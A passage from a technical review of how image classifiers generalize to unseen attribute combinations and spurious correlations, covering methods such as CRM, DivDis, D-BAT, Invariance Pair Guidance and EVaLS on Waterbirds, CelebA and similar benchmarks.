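CRM requires an attribute label for every training example, because its first step is to predict the attribute. Mahajan and colleagues call this a key limitation and leave to future work the option of inferring the attributes first, as some methods for rare groups do.

No amount of training data from only three of the four Waterbirds groups can test the additivity assumption. Any three distributions fit the additive form, because there are four energies to choose and only three groups to match. The assumption therefore constrains only the prediction for the missing group. A larger grid can test additivity if training includes more than the minimum number of combinations, because additivity could fail on each extra one.

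Additivity also doesn't prevent a network from learning the shortcut of looking at the bird only when there is water behind it. E₁ is a function of the whole picture, so the network can give waterbirds a low energy on water and a high one on land, and still fit all three seen groups. The proof rules this out by requiring the classifier to be exact on every possible picture, including pictures of waterbirds on land. In theory, unlimited data would achieve this, because the theorem assumes every picture has some tiny probability in every group. A real training set contains no pictures of waterbirds on land, so the network has to extrapolate to them. CRM's scores therefore depend on both the additive form and how well a pretrained ResNet-50 extrapolates.

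*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) raises a related problem for models that produce images. Efficiently sampling from an unseen combination's distribution may not be possible, even when that distribution can be written in terms of seen ones. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and a popular shortcut is to add and subtract the models' outputs for the seen combinations at each step. This shortcut is not guaranteed to work, even when the formula holds for the finished images.

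Finally, CRM needs to know or assume how common each group is at test time. On CelebA, replacing the uniform prior with the test set's actual group frequencies raised average accuracy from 91.1% to 94.3% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 81.8% to 34.1%. Using the actual frequencies favours accuracy on common groups over accuracy on rare ones, such as blond men. The uniform prior is the right choice if every group matters equally, but choosing it is a decision about what to optimise, and a large part of CRM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA depends on that choice.

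### Varying which combinations are in training

Waterbirds has only four groups, so it is poorly suited to studying how many combinations a network needs to see. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) used larger grids of combinations, from image datasets with two labelled properties, such as colour and shape, and n values for each. Each value appears in exactly k combinations in training, and the remaining combinations are used for testing. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to predict both properties. To give the networks the best chance, they chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the test combinations, which the leave-one-group-out protocol forbids.

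The networks still did badly on small grids. When each property had three values and each value appeared in two training combinations, accuracy was near 100% on the six seen combinations, but digit recognition on coloured digits fell by around 78% on the three unseen ones. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one property fell much less, by between 3% and 17%. This fits the idea that networks rely on whichever property is easier to learn.

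All three unseen combinations in that experiment are in the hull, because the six seen ones connect every value to every other. Being in the hull therefore means that a learner could predict a combination if the data were additive and the learner used that additivity, but nothing in particular leads an ordinary network to use it.

Uselis and colleagues also tested whether more data would help. When they increased the number of training images fourfold, up to 120,000 for two of the datasets, accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60–80% below accuracy on seen ones. But each value appeared in only one combination (n = 3, k = 1), so the attributes were completely correlated. More pictures of red squares, green circles and blue triangles cannot show whether a label refers to colour or shape. The result is therefore expected, and it is little evidence about whether more data helps when the seen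 combinations are connected.

Their evidence that diversity helps is better. In one series of experiments, they fixed the dataset size and increased the number of values, leaving out one combination per value, and accuracy on the unseen combinations improved. It also improved when they fixed the number of values and increased k.

They then looked at how the networks represented the images. A representation is linearly factored if the features of a red square are the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "square". This is the same additivity as before, but of features instead of energies. With up to 10% of combinations in training, the features did not distinguish the properties well, and accuracy on unseen combinations was at chance. With 25–75%, a classifier trained on every combination could predict both properties perfectly from the features, but the networks' own accuracy on unseen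 combinations was only 60–80%. Above 75%, sums of vectors explained more than 80% of the variation in the features, and accuracy passed 90% on most datasets.

Uselis and colleagues prove that if the features are linearly factored and the vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to get all the others right. On a ten-by-ten grid, that is 20 combinations out of 100. The hull suggests that the seen combinations must also be connected. If two colours appeared only with squares and circles, and two others only with triangles and stars, the two halves would be unrelated. The networks needed more than 75 combinations before they developed linearly factored features by themselves. Most of the data is therefore needed for the network to learn the additive structure, which CRM builds in from the start.

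*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues the converse, that under standard training, a model can learn to classify all combinations correctly from a limited set only if its features are linearly factored, with nearly perpendicular directions for different properties. It finds much of this structure in CLIP and SigLIP, two families of models trained on captioned images, and the models with more of it tend to do better on unseen combinations.

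Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared diversity and volume more cleanly in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*. They trained diffusion models to draw simple objects with a requested shape and colour, using four shapes and eight colours. They fixed the total at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images and varied how many of the 32 combinations those images covered. Covering more combinations raised accuracy on the unseen ones, even though it left fewer images of each seen combination. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently raise it. With 10,000 images covering 75% of combinations, the models drew every unseen combination correctly.

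In a further test with up to eight shapes and 16 colours, accuracy on unseen combinations was about 40% when each shape appeared with two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. Part of this gain may come from the hull, because connecting four shapes and eight colours takes at least 11 combinations and a quarter of that grid is only eight. But accuracy kept improving as the number of combinations rose well beyond the minimum, as it did for Uselis and colleagues.

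Diversity was not enough for every pair of properties. When Sethi and colleagues combined colour with the number of objects, accuracy on the number rose from 38.2% to 97.4% as coverage increased from 25% to 75%. When they combined shape with the number of objects, the models drew the right shape in only 10.0% of images even at 75% coverage. Most of these images contained objects that touched and merged, which changed both the apparent shape and the count. Additivity excludes this kind of interaction between properties.

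### Building the separation into the network

Camposampiero and colleagues tested more than 5,000 vision models, including plain multilayer networks, several kinds of convolutional network and transformers, to see whether some architectures recombine properties better than others. Nearly every model was perfect on combinations seen in training, and none performed well on property values that were entirely new.

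In the hardest test with familiar values, an unseen combination could share as little as one property with any training example. These combinations are still in the hull, because training includes examples that change one property at a time from a common starting point. Most models did poorly on them, and training for up to 240 times as many steps didn't change the overall pattern. Models pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse than models trained from scratch. Uselis and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because they trained only a small classifier on fixed pretrained features, whereas Camposampiero and colleagues retrained the networks.

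What did help was a separate network for each property. This beat ConvNeXt, the best ordinary architecture, by an average of 21.38%, but it multiplies the number of parameters. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore designed Attribute Invariant Networks, which give each property its own first layer and its own output layer and share everything in between. Errors in predicting colour then never alter the first layer used for shape. Compared with an ordinary ResNet-18, this raised average accuracy on unseen combinations by 23.43% and added 6.4–16% more parameters, against 300–600% for fully separate networks. The table shows accuracy in percent on four of the six datasets:

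| Dataset | ResNet-18 | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| CLEVR | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |

Like CRM, these designs need a label for every property. They make it easier for a network to treat the properties separately but don't force it to. Each separate network still receives the whole image, so the one for shape can use colour if colour predicts shape in training. Even fully separate networks got fewer than half of the unseen combinations right on Cars3D.

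## Training data with no counterexamples at all

When every waterbird in training is on water and every landbird is on land, additivity cannot be used to predict the two missing groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Classifying by bird and classifying by background both fit every training picture, so a network could learn either rule.

### The rules that fit

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe this kind of underspecification using a set of near-optimal rules. Let F be all the rules a network could represent and L_p(f) the average loss of rule f on the distribution p that the training data comes from. For a small tolerance ε, the near-optimal set is

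$$\mathcal F^{\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal F:\;L_p(f)\le\varepsilon\}$$

Under complete correlation, this set contains the background rule even when ε is zero. Holding out some training pictures for validation doesn't help, because all the rules in the set produce nearly the same predictions on the held-out pictures.

Among rules that depend only on the kind of bird and the kind of background, four fit the training data perfectly:

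| Answer "waterbird" when | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| the bird is a waterbird | right | right |
| the background is water | wrong | wrong |
| both are true | right | wrong |
| either is true | wrong | right |

Three of the four have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

A test set can distinguish two rules only if they classify at least one of its pictures differently. Lee and colleagues therefore treat two rules as equivalent, relative to a set of pictures, if they agree on every picture in it. A single picture of a waterbird on land distinguishes the bird rule from the background rule, and its label shows which is right. Ruling out all three wrong rules requires a labelled picture from each mismatched group.

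When every training picture fits the spurious correlation, adding more pictures of the same kind does not help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a related result for methods that learn from several environments. If the spurious attribute relates to the label in the same way in every environment, the features that would still work after a shift can be impossible to identify, even with unlimited data.

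When training data has no counterexamples, what a network learns depends on its inductive biases. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that standard training favours a shortcut in one simple problem. Such a bias can also be seen in real networks trained on Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always match. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) reports results for two tasks on this dataset, classifying the bird and classifying the background. The training labels are effectively the same for both, but ERM's worst-group accuracy was 37.9% for the bird and 62.7% for the background, so these networks favoured the background.

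ERM's score also varies a lot between papers. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) lists 46.4% for ERM on Waterbirds-100, while Lee and colleagues got 7.0% on Waterbirds-CC, their own fully correlated version. The datasets differ slightly. Waterbirds-CC deletes the 240 mismatched pictures, while Waterbirds-100 probably puts those birds on matching backgrounds, since Surner and colleagues' percentages imply a training set of about 4,795. But group DRO's scores differ too, at 47.1% for Lee and colleagues and 27.6% in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, even though both experiments delete the mismatched groups. A baseline copied from another paper is therefore a poor reference point in this setting.

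### A formula for the error on the worst group

The discussion so far assumes that the bird alone is enough to fit the training data perfectly. If some birds are hard to make out, training favours using the background as well.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a formula for the resulting error. They assume that the features reaching the network's last layer form a Gaussian cloud for each group, that all the clouds have the same shape, and that changing the background moves the cloud by the same amount for either kind of bird. Training contains only the two matched groups, in equal numbers. The error rate on the worst group is then

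$$E=\Phi\Big(\pm\tfrac12\,\mathrm{cor}(\beta,\Delta_{\text{spur}})\,\|\Delta_{\text{spur}}\|_\Sigma-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{cor}(\beta,\Delta_{\text{core}})\,\|\Delta_{\text{core}}\|_\Sigma\Big)$$

The terms are:

- Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It converts any number into a probability, with Φ(0) = ½.
- β is the vector of last-layer weights, so the classifier's score for a picture is the product of β and the picture's features.
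- Δ_core is the difference between the average features of waterbirds and landbirds on the same background.
- Δ_spur is the difference between the average features of water and land pictures of the same kind of bird.
- ‖v‖_Σ is the length of a vector v, weighted by Σ, the covariance of the features within a group.
- cor(β, v) measures how well the weights line up with v. It is β·v divided by the lengths of both vectors.
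- The sign is plus when the unseen groups are the worst, which is the case whenever the classifier counts water as evidence for a waterbird. Otherwise it is minus, and the seen groups are the worst.

The formula is simpler than it looks, because the length of each Δ cancels. Write

$$s=\frac{\beta\cdot\Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\|\beta\|_\Sigma},\qquad c=\frac{\beta\cdot\Delta_{\text{core}}}{\|\beta\|_\Sigma}$$

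Here s is how far the score moves, in standard deviations, when only the background changes, and c is how far it moves when only the bird changes. The error is Φ((s − c)/2) on the unseen groups and Φ(−(s + c)/2) on the seen ones. A classifier that relies equally on bird and background (s = c) is wrong on half of the pictures from the unseen groups, however accurate it is on the seen ones.

In the earlier example with four round clouds, suppose training contains only the clouds at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the label is the sign of the first coordinate. The best rule for the training data weighs both coordinates equally, and is right on 92% of each seen cloud and 50% of each unseen one. A rule that uses only the first coordinate would be right on 84% of each of the four clouds, but this is 8 points worse on the training data. If the second coordinates are ±1.5 instead, the best training rule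 is right on 96% of each seen cloud and only 24% of each unseen one.

Park and colleagues turn the formula into a training method by adding to group DRO a penalty for aligning with Δ_spur and a reward for aligning with Δ_core. But estimating Δ_spur requires pictures of one kind of bird on both backgrounds, and estimating Δ_core requires pictures of both kinds of bird on one background. Only the sum of the two vectors can be estimated from two matched groups, so the method can't be used in the exact setting the formula describes.

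The paper's own test with an absent group removes only one of the four combinations of digit class and colour, so the training data still contains counterexamples. The method scored 59.6% on the worst group, against 44.1% for group DRO and 9.7% for ERM. That is a good score, because 25% of the labels in the standard version of this dataset are wrong, which limits accuracy to about 75%.

### Learning several rules and choosing one

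Lee and colleagues' method, Diversify and Disambiguate (DivDis), learns more than one rule that fits the training data and uses a few extra labels to choose between them. It also needs unlabelled pictures from the test distribution. By default it works as follows:

1. Build a network with a shared body and two output layers, called heads.
2. Train both heads to predict the labels of the training pictures.
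3. At the same time, penalise any statistical dependence between the two heads' predictions on the unlabelled pictures.
4. Find the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, label 16 of them by hand, and keep the head that gets more of them right.

The first three steps minimise

$$\sum_i L_{\text{train}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j}I(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

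where f_i is head i and ŷ_i is its prediction. The first term is the ordinary training loss. I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. The last term is optional and keeps the share of each label that a head predicts close to an expected share p(y), because a head that always gives the same answer would be trivially independent of the other.

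Rewarding disagreement alone could produce one head that predicts "waterbird" whenever there is water and another that always predicts the opposite. Both heads use only the background. DivDis penalises them because their mutual information is as high as possible.

For Waterbirds-CC, the unlabelled pictures are the original Waterbirds validation set, in which each kind of bird is equally common on land and water, so bird and background are independent. Of the four rules that fit the training data, the bird rule and the background rule are the only pair whose predictions are independent on this set, so the penalty should favour that pair.

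DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC, against 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using the same kind of extra labels to choose the better of two ordinary networks gave only 36.0%, so nearly all the gain comes from training DivDis's heads to differ. JTT scored 26.5%. On a version of MultiNLI with complete correlation, DivDis scored 71.5%, and neither JTT nor group DRO exceeded 41%.

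In the MNIST-CIFAR experiment, each picture joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In training, zeros always appear with cars and ones with trucks. At test, the digits and vehicles are unrelated, and the vehicle gives the correct label. ERM, JTT and group DRO did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. DivDis scored over 75%, and a single label was enough to pick the better of its two heads. A person who knows the task could also choose without test labels, because heat maps on a training picture showed one head using the digit and the other using the vehicle.

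Lee and colleagues also calculate how many labels are enough if one picks the pictures at random. With N heads, and a gap of Δ between the error rates of the best and second-best, it takes

$$m=\frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels to choose the best head with probability at least 1 − δ. For two heads that are 40 points apart, 55 labels give 95% confidence. Labelling only pictures on which the heads disagree is cheaper, because the rest say little about which head is better.

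The results are weaker when there are more cues or when the data is less artificial. On collages of four small images, each of which predicts the label in training, DivDis with four heads learned the digits almost perfectly. But its best head for the CIFAR photographs, the hardest of the four, was right 53.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. On CelebA, with wavy hair as the label and high cheekbones as the spurious attribute, DivDis scored 67.1%, below ERM (71.9%) and group DRO (83.7%).

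Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on chest X-rays, where a drain used to treat a collapsed lung often reveals the diagnosis. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the area under the ROC curve (how well the model's scores separate sick from healthy patients) from 0.717 to 0.737. A simpler method using the same unlabelled X-rays reached 0.721.

DivDis sees the mismatched groups in Waterbirds-CC during training. It trains on 599 unlabelled pictures of them, about half of the unlabelled set. The 16 pictures that get labels are also likely to be mismatched, because a bird head and a background head disagree on mismatched pictures. DivDis therefore shows that a network can learn the bird rule without *labelled* counterexamples in the main training set, but not that it can learn the rule without any counterexamples.

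### Dependence on the unlabelled data and the network

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) that this approach works well only with the right mix of unlabelled data and the right network. They tested DivDis and a similar method, D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* (2022). D-BAT trains an ordinary model first, then a second that fits the same labels but disagrees with the first on as many unlabelled pictures as possible.

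The spurious ratio measures the mix of unlabelled data as the share of examples on which the spurious rule gives the right answer. For Waterbirds, it would be 1 if all the unlabelled birds were on matching backgrounds, 0.5 if half were, and 0 if none were.

Benoit and colleagues give a two-dimensional example with points in a square centred on the origin. The true label depends on whether a point is in the left or right half. The training data cover only the upper-left and lower-right quarters, so top versus bottom predicts the training labels as well as left versus right does. Suppose the first model learns top versus bottom, and the second model's boundary must also be a straight line through the centre. To compare the two methods fairly, Benoit and colleagues made a version of DivDis that also trains its models one after the other. The table shows the second model that each method finds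 and its accuracy over the whole square.

| Unlabelled points | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two quarters missing from training (ratio 0) | True rule, 100% | Diagonal line, 75% |
| All four quarters equally (ratio 0.5) | First rule reversed, 50% | True rule, 100% |

At ratio 0, the true rule and the first rule disagree on every unlabelled point, which is what D-BAT rewards. DivDis instead favours a rule that agrees with the first on half of those points. A diagonal line through the two quarters missing from the training data does this and still fits that data.

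At ratio 0.5, the true rule agrees with the first on half of the points, so it fits DivDis's objective. D-BAT still rewards disagreement everywhere, including in the two quarters where the first rule matches the labels. With a strong enough penalty, its second rule is the reverse of the first and gets every training point wrong. In this example, each method recovers the true rule at only one ratio, which is different for the two methods.

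The same pattern appeared in MNIST-CIFAR, where accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the ratio moved away from each method's best. Adjusting the strength of the disagreement penalty didn't make up for the loss. When the ratio approached 1, both methods' accuracy fell to chance, since the unlabelled pictures then contained no counterexamples either. But the drop is probably smaller on realistic data. On CelebA with complete correlation, varying the ratio between 0 and 0.5 changed average accuracy by less than 2 points for either method. A ratio of 1 lowered accuracy by 10 points for D-BAT and 13 for sequential DivDis, compared with each method's best.

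The objection still affects how to interpret the 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC. The Waterbirds validation set has a ratio of 0.5, the best value for DivDis, because Sagawa and colleagues balanced it for a different purpose. A developer who collects unlabelled pictures after deployment can't choose the ratio, or measure it without labels. If the spurious correlation is common in the world, most of those pictures will follow it.

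The network matters at least as much. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, DivDis scored 81.3% on Waterbirds-CC, close to Lee and colleagues' result, but without pretraining it scored 28.9%. D-BAT's score fell from 59.1% with pretraining to 25.3% without it. Even among pretrained networks, Benoit and colleagues found gaps of 10 to 20 points between the best and second best, and a different network was best on another dataset.

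Even without pretraining, DivDis and D-BAT found rules that suited the network well, but neither found the rule that identifies the bird. To check how well a rule suits a network, Benoit and colleagues trained two new networks on labels produced by that rule and measured how often the two agreed on other pictures. Agreement was about 90% for the rules that DivDis and D-BAT found without pretraining, 84% for the true bird labels and 55% for random labels.

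Learning more rules doesn't solve this in practice. With a second-best choice of network, going from two rules to five left D-BAT at 57.1% and DivDis at around 50%. There is also a theoretical reason not to expect much from diversity alone. Take four test pictures that are all waterbirds. There are seven ways to label them such that any two agree on at most two pictures and none gets more than two right:

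$$0000,\;1100,\;0011,\;1010,\;0101,\;1001,\;0110$$

where 1 means "waterbird". Benoit and colleagues prove that for a larger test set there can be almost twice as many diverse rules as there are pictures, with none better than guessing. Something else has to make the right rule likely to be among those found.

The best network can depend on the unlabelled data too. Benoit and colleagues used CIFAR-10 photographs with training labels that fitted the true rule and two others, one easy for a plain multilayer network to learn and one easy for a ResNet-18. They then changed only the unlabelled set. With one set, D-BAT scored 89.2% using the multilayer network and 56.7% using the ResNet. With the other, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. Each network did well when the unlabelled photographs contradicted the rule it would otherwise have learned, so nobody could have picked the better network from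 the labelled data alone.

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to train disagreeing models without a separate unlabelled set, which would keep the missing groups unseen. But under complete correlation, a rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background agree on every training picture, so disagreement on those pictures cannot separate the two rules.

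### Showing the network what to ignore

Information can also come from a person who already knows which attribute is spurious. Surner and colleagues supply this knowledge as invariance pairs. Each pair shows the same bird pasted onto a land background and a water background, and the network should treat the two pictures alike.

The method, Invariance Pair Guidance, makes two updates at each training step. The first uses the pairs. It computes how much each last-layer feature contributes to the score for each label, and moves the network towards giving both pictures in a pair the same contributions. The network could achieve this by giving every picture the same contributions, so a further term keeps birds of different kinds apart. The second update uses the ordinary training pictures. If the network still gives the two pictures different answers in too many pairs, the method makes the second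 update smaller than the first. Otherwise the second update can be up to twice as large.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100. GALS and EPG are earlier methods that guide the network towards the relevant part of the image, and the EPG score is the highest among three variants.

| Method | Extra information | Mismatched pictures added | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 0 | 37.9 |
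| EPG | Boxes around the object | 0 | 56.1 |
| GALS | Attention maps derived from language | 0 | 56.7 |
| Invariance Pair Guidance | 40 pairs | 40 | 83.9 |
| Invariance Pair Guidance | 124 pairs | 124 | 86.3 |
| Invariance Pair Guidance | 1,208 pairs | 1,208 | 87.0 |

Surner and colleagues' method trains on pictures from the groups missing from the original training set, although they describe their result as extrapolation to unseen groups. One picture in every pair is a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, and the term that separates different kinds of birds uses the pairs' labels. Only ERM, EPG and GALS trained without any pictures of these groups, and none of the three exceeded 57%.

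For group DRO on standard Waterbirds, which has 240 mismatched pictures, Park and colleagues list 78.6% and another paper lists 91.4%. Getting 83.9% from 40 pairs is therefore efficient, but it still involves training on a few counterexamples rather than none. The baselines in the table did not get these 40 pictures, and a fair comparison would give them to group DRO or to last-layer retraining.

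When Surner and colleagues reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background, pairs with the same background and different birds gave 86.7%. The labelled pictures alone support both tasks equally, so the pairs must have determined whether the network learned to name the bird or the background.

Perfect pairs are possible on Waterbirds because the experimenter has the birds and backgrounds separately and can paste any bird onto any background. On CelebA, Surner and colleagues had to use an image editor to change a person's apparent gender while keeping the hair colour. The edits often changed other things too, and worst-group accuracy with these pairs was 74.7%, with a standard deviation of 8.1 over ten runs. ERM scored 47.8% and JTT, which needs no pairs, scored 81.1%. All four CelebA groups were in training, so this doesn't test missing groups, but it suggests that pairs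 will help less when nobody can change the spurious attribute alone.

Prior knowledge about types of features can also help. In *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021) train one model that relies mainly on shape, because its input is an edge drawing, and another that relies mainly on texture, because it processes only small patches. Each model labels the unlabelled pictures about which it is most confident, and both then train on the combined labels. Jain and colleagues found that this can steer the models away from a spurious correlation if it doesn't hold in the unlabelled pictures. As with DivDis, the groups missing from the labelled data are then present in the unlabelled data. The approach also requires the spurious cue to be mainly shape or mainly texture, so that one of the two models is less exposed to it.

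*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trains a network to ignore backgrounds before training it on the labelled birds. On a version of Waterbirds with complete correlation between bird type and background, worst-group accuracy stayed above 90%, nearly the same as at 95% correlation. Accuracy dropped noticeably for every other method in the comparison. However, "complete correlation" describes only the labelled birds, so whether the mismatched groups were unseen depends on what the earlier training pictures contained.

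## Attribute values and spurious cues that never appeared in training

In the experiments so far, every background in the test pictures also appeared in training, even if one kind of bird was never shown against it. A test with birds in a desert is different because the training data contains no deserts.

### New attribute values

Yang and colleagues describe this difference using Bayes' rule. They treat a picture x as a set of core features, x_core, plus an attribute a, and write the probability of label y as

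$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

For Waterbirds, the first fraction measures how strongly the bird's appearance points to label y, and P(y) is how common the label is. The middle fraction is the background's contribution. Among birds that look like this one, it compares how often background a occurs when the label is y with how often it occurs overall.

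If the training data has no waterbirds on land, this fraction is zero for the label "waterbird" on any land picture where the bird could be either kind. The training data then implies a definite label, which is wrong for every waterbird on land. For a desert background, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the fraction is undefined and the training data implies no label.

Yang and colleagues ran 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. They tried 16 random settings for each algorithm and repeated the best one with three random seeds. In their main comparison, no method had attribute labels in training or validation, so they chose settings by accuracy on the worst class. They found that existing methods improved on ERM's worst-group accuracy for spurious correlations and class imbalance, but not for attribute generalization,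 where performance got worse.

Yang and colleagues ran a second experiment that helps explain why. They trained the feature extractor and the last layer separately, balancing the groups (or the classes) in the training data for one of them at a time. Balancing the last layer's data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points for spurious correlations and 11.9 points for class imbalance. For attribute generalization, where there are no examples of the new value to upweight, balancing the data for either part lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points.

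Three of the 12 datasets fall mainly under attribute generalization. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The third column is the average over the 16 methods other than ERM in the main comparison.

| Dataset | ERM | Average of other methods | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
| Living17 | 27.7 | 28.6 | 33.1 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 31.3 | 38.0 |

Most of the apparent harm comes from NICO++, where 14 of the 16 methods score below ERM. But NICO++ doesn't belong in this category, because its training data includes every class and context and lacks only some combinations of them. Its scores are also very noisy. Some methods scored exactly 33.3 or 25.0 in all three runs, which suggests that the worst test group contains only about a dozen images.

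Living17 is a poor fit for a different reason. It groups ImageNet's animals into 17 broad classes and tests on subtypes that were not in training. A new subtype changes the animal itself, so a network may score low simply because it doesn't recognise the animal, with no spurious cue involved. The best method here, which retrains the last layer with reweighted classes, beat ERM by 5.4 points with standard deviations of about one point or less, so the conclusion that there has been no progress on this category is a little too strong.

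That leaves ImageNetBG, which comes from a challenge about reliance on backgrounds, as the dataset closest to the case of birds in a desert. Thirteen of the 16 methods scored within about two points of ERM on it.

The main results also omit IRM and two other methods that look for features that are stable across environments, presumably because they need attribute labels. These methods might have been expected to help. Group DRO is included, but without those labels it can only minimise the loss of the worst class.

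### Cues that nobody labelled

A cue can also be present in the training data without being labelled. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, using their own version of the Dominoes dataset. The top half of each image shows a vehicle or an animal, which determines the label. The bottom half shows a handwritten digit or an item of clothing, coloured red or green. In training, the style of the bottom half (digit or clothing) matches the label 75% of the time, and its colour matches 85%, 90% or 95% of the time. The experimenters supply labels for style but not for colour. The test groups are the eight combinations of label, style and colour.

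At 95%, the unlabelled cue accounts for most of the loss in accuracy. An ordinary network correctly classified 98.1% of vehicles above red clothing but only 36.8% of vehicles above green clothing.

Ghaznavi and colleagues compared three ways of refitting this network's last layer. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits it on a set balanced by label and style. Their method, EVaLS, uses no labels for either cue. For each class, it refits on the k held-out pictures with the highest loss and the k with the lowest. High-loss pictures tend to be exceptions to whatever cue the network relies on, so this selection doesn't require knowing the cue. To choose k, EVaLS uses the network's predictions to split other held-out pictures into artificial environments, then picks the value that gives the highest accuracy on the worst environment. A variant, EVaLS-GL, chooses k with the style labels instead. The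 table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Colour matches label | ERM | DFR | EVaLS-GL | EVaLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 68.3 | 70.7 | 70.1 | 73.0 |
| 90% | 50.6 | 60.2 | 63.6 | 67.1 |
| 95% | 36.8 | 42.7 | 48.5 | 51.2 |

In the 95% case, DFR scores about 77% with labels for both cues, nearly 35 points higher than without the colour labels. Balancing by style makes style useless for predicting the label, but colour still matches the label in 95% of the balanced set, so the refitted layer can still rely on colour.

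EVaLS beats DFR by 8 points at 95%, but its lead at 85% is within the noise. At 95%, all three kinds of refitting also lowered average accuracy by 14 to 18 points. The advantage of not using labels is smaller on UrbanCars, a dataset of urban and country cars with two spurious cues (the background and an object beside the car). The training groups cover only one cue, but DFR scored 79.6%, compared with 82.1% for EVaLS and 18.7% for ERM. On Waterbirds, where the labels cover the one cue the experimenters added, DFR leads EVaLS 92.9% to 88.4%.

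An unlabelled cue is an easier problem than an unseen group, because the data still contain exceptions to the cue. Even at 95%, the Dominoes training set contains 2,000 exceptions to the colour rule. EVaLS depends on finding similar exceptions in the held-out data, so it has nothing to select if there are none. Ghaznavi and colleagues prove that the method can work if, within a class, the network's scores form one bell curve for the exceptions and a narrower one for the remaining pictures. Some choice of high-loss and low-loss cut-offs then selects equal numbers of both, however rare the exceptions are. On Waterbirds, the curve for the exceptions was wider in both classes, but only slightly in one of them (standard deviations of 6.31 and 6.23).

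Labels for the wrong attribute can be no more useful than having no labels. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) begins with a real model that diagnosed chest X-rays more accurately for one sex than the other. Balancing the training data by sex did not fix this. Later work found that the model relied on chest drains and ECG wires, which men and women had in different proportions.

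Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation with digits, chest X-rays, celebrity portraits and online comments. An attribute S defines two subgroups, and a spurious attribute A matches the label in 95% of one and 80% of the other. An ordinary model is usually less accurate on one subgroup, so a developer might be tempted to balance the data by S. The researchers trained models with group DRO, resampling and two methods that change the network itself, using different groupings. The table gives percent accuracy across the two S subgroups, averaged over group DRO and resampling.

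| Groups used in training | Worse subgroup | Gap between subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5 | 6.4 |
| S | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| S and label | 69.9 | 7.4 |
| A and label | 77.9 | 3.2 |
| A, S and label | 79.2 | 2.0 |
| Random | 69.3 | 7.5 |

Grouping by S did not help even the S subgroups, while grouping by A and label helped them a lot. The small losses in the table are within the noise, but grouping by S reduced overall performance in 10 of the 16 experiments across all four methods and four datasets.

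Their explanation is that a grouping works if reweighting its groups can bring the training data close to an unbiased test distribution. Let q_g be the share at test of each combination g of label, A and S, and let p_g be its share in the reweighted training data. The distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D=\sum_g q_g\ln\frac{q_g}{p_g}$$

(The paper prints the formula with the two distributions swapped, but its numbers match this version.) D is 0.527 in the original data. Balancing by S does not change it, because S was already balanced. Balancing by A and label reduces it to 0.113, and balancing by all three reduces it to zero. D correlates strongly with performance, with absolute coefficients between 0.73 and 0.97. However, nearly all the groupings have a D of either about 0.11 or 0.527, so this is close to a comparison of two clusters.

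If a test group is missing from training, its p_g is zero under every weighting and D is infinite, so no choice of subgroups can recover the test distribution.

Standard benchmarks probably contain unlabelled cues as well. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* finds that the group labels in standard image datasets don't fully capture the spurious correlations present. A model could therefore do well on every labelled group in a benchmark but fail on a group the benchmark doesn't define.

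### Held-out cues for vision-language models

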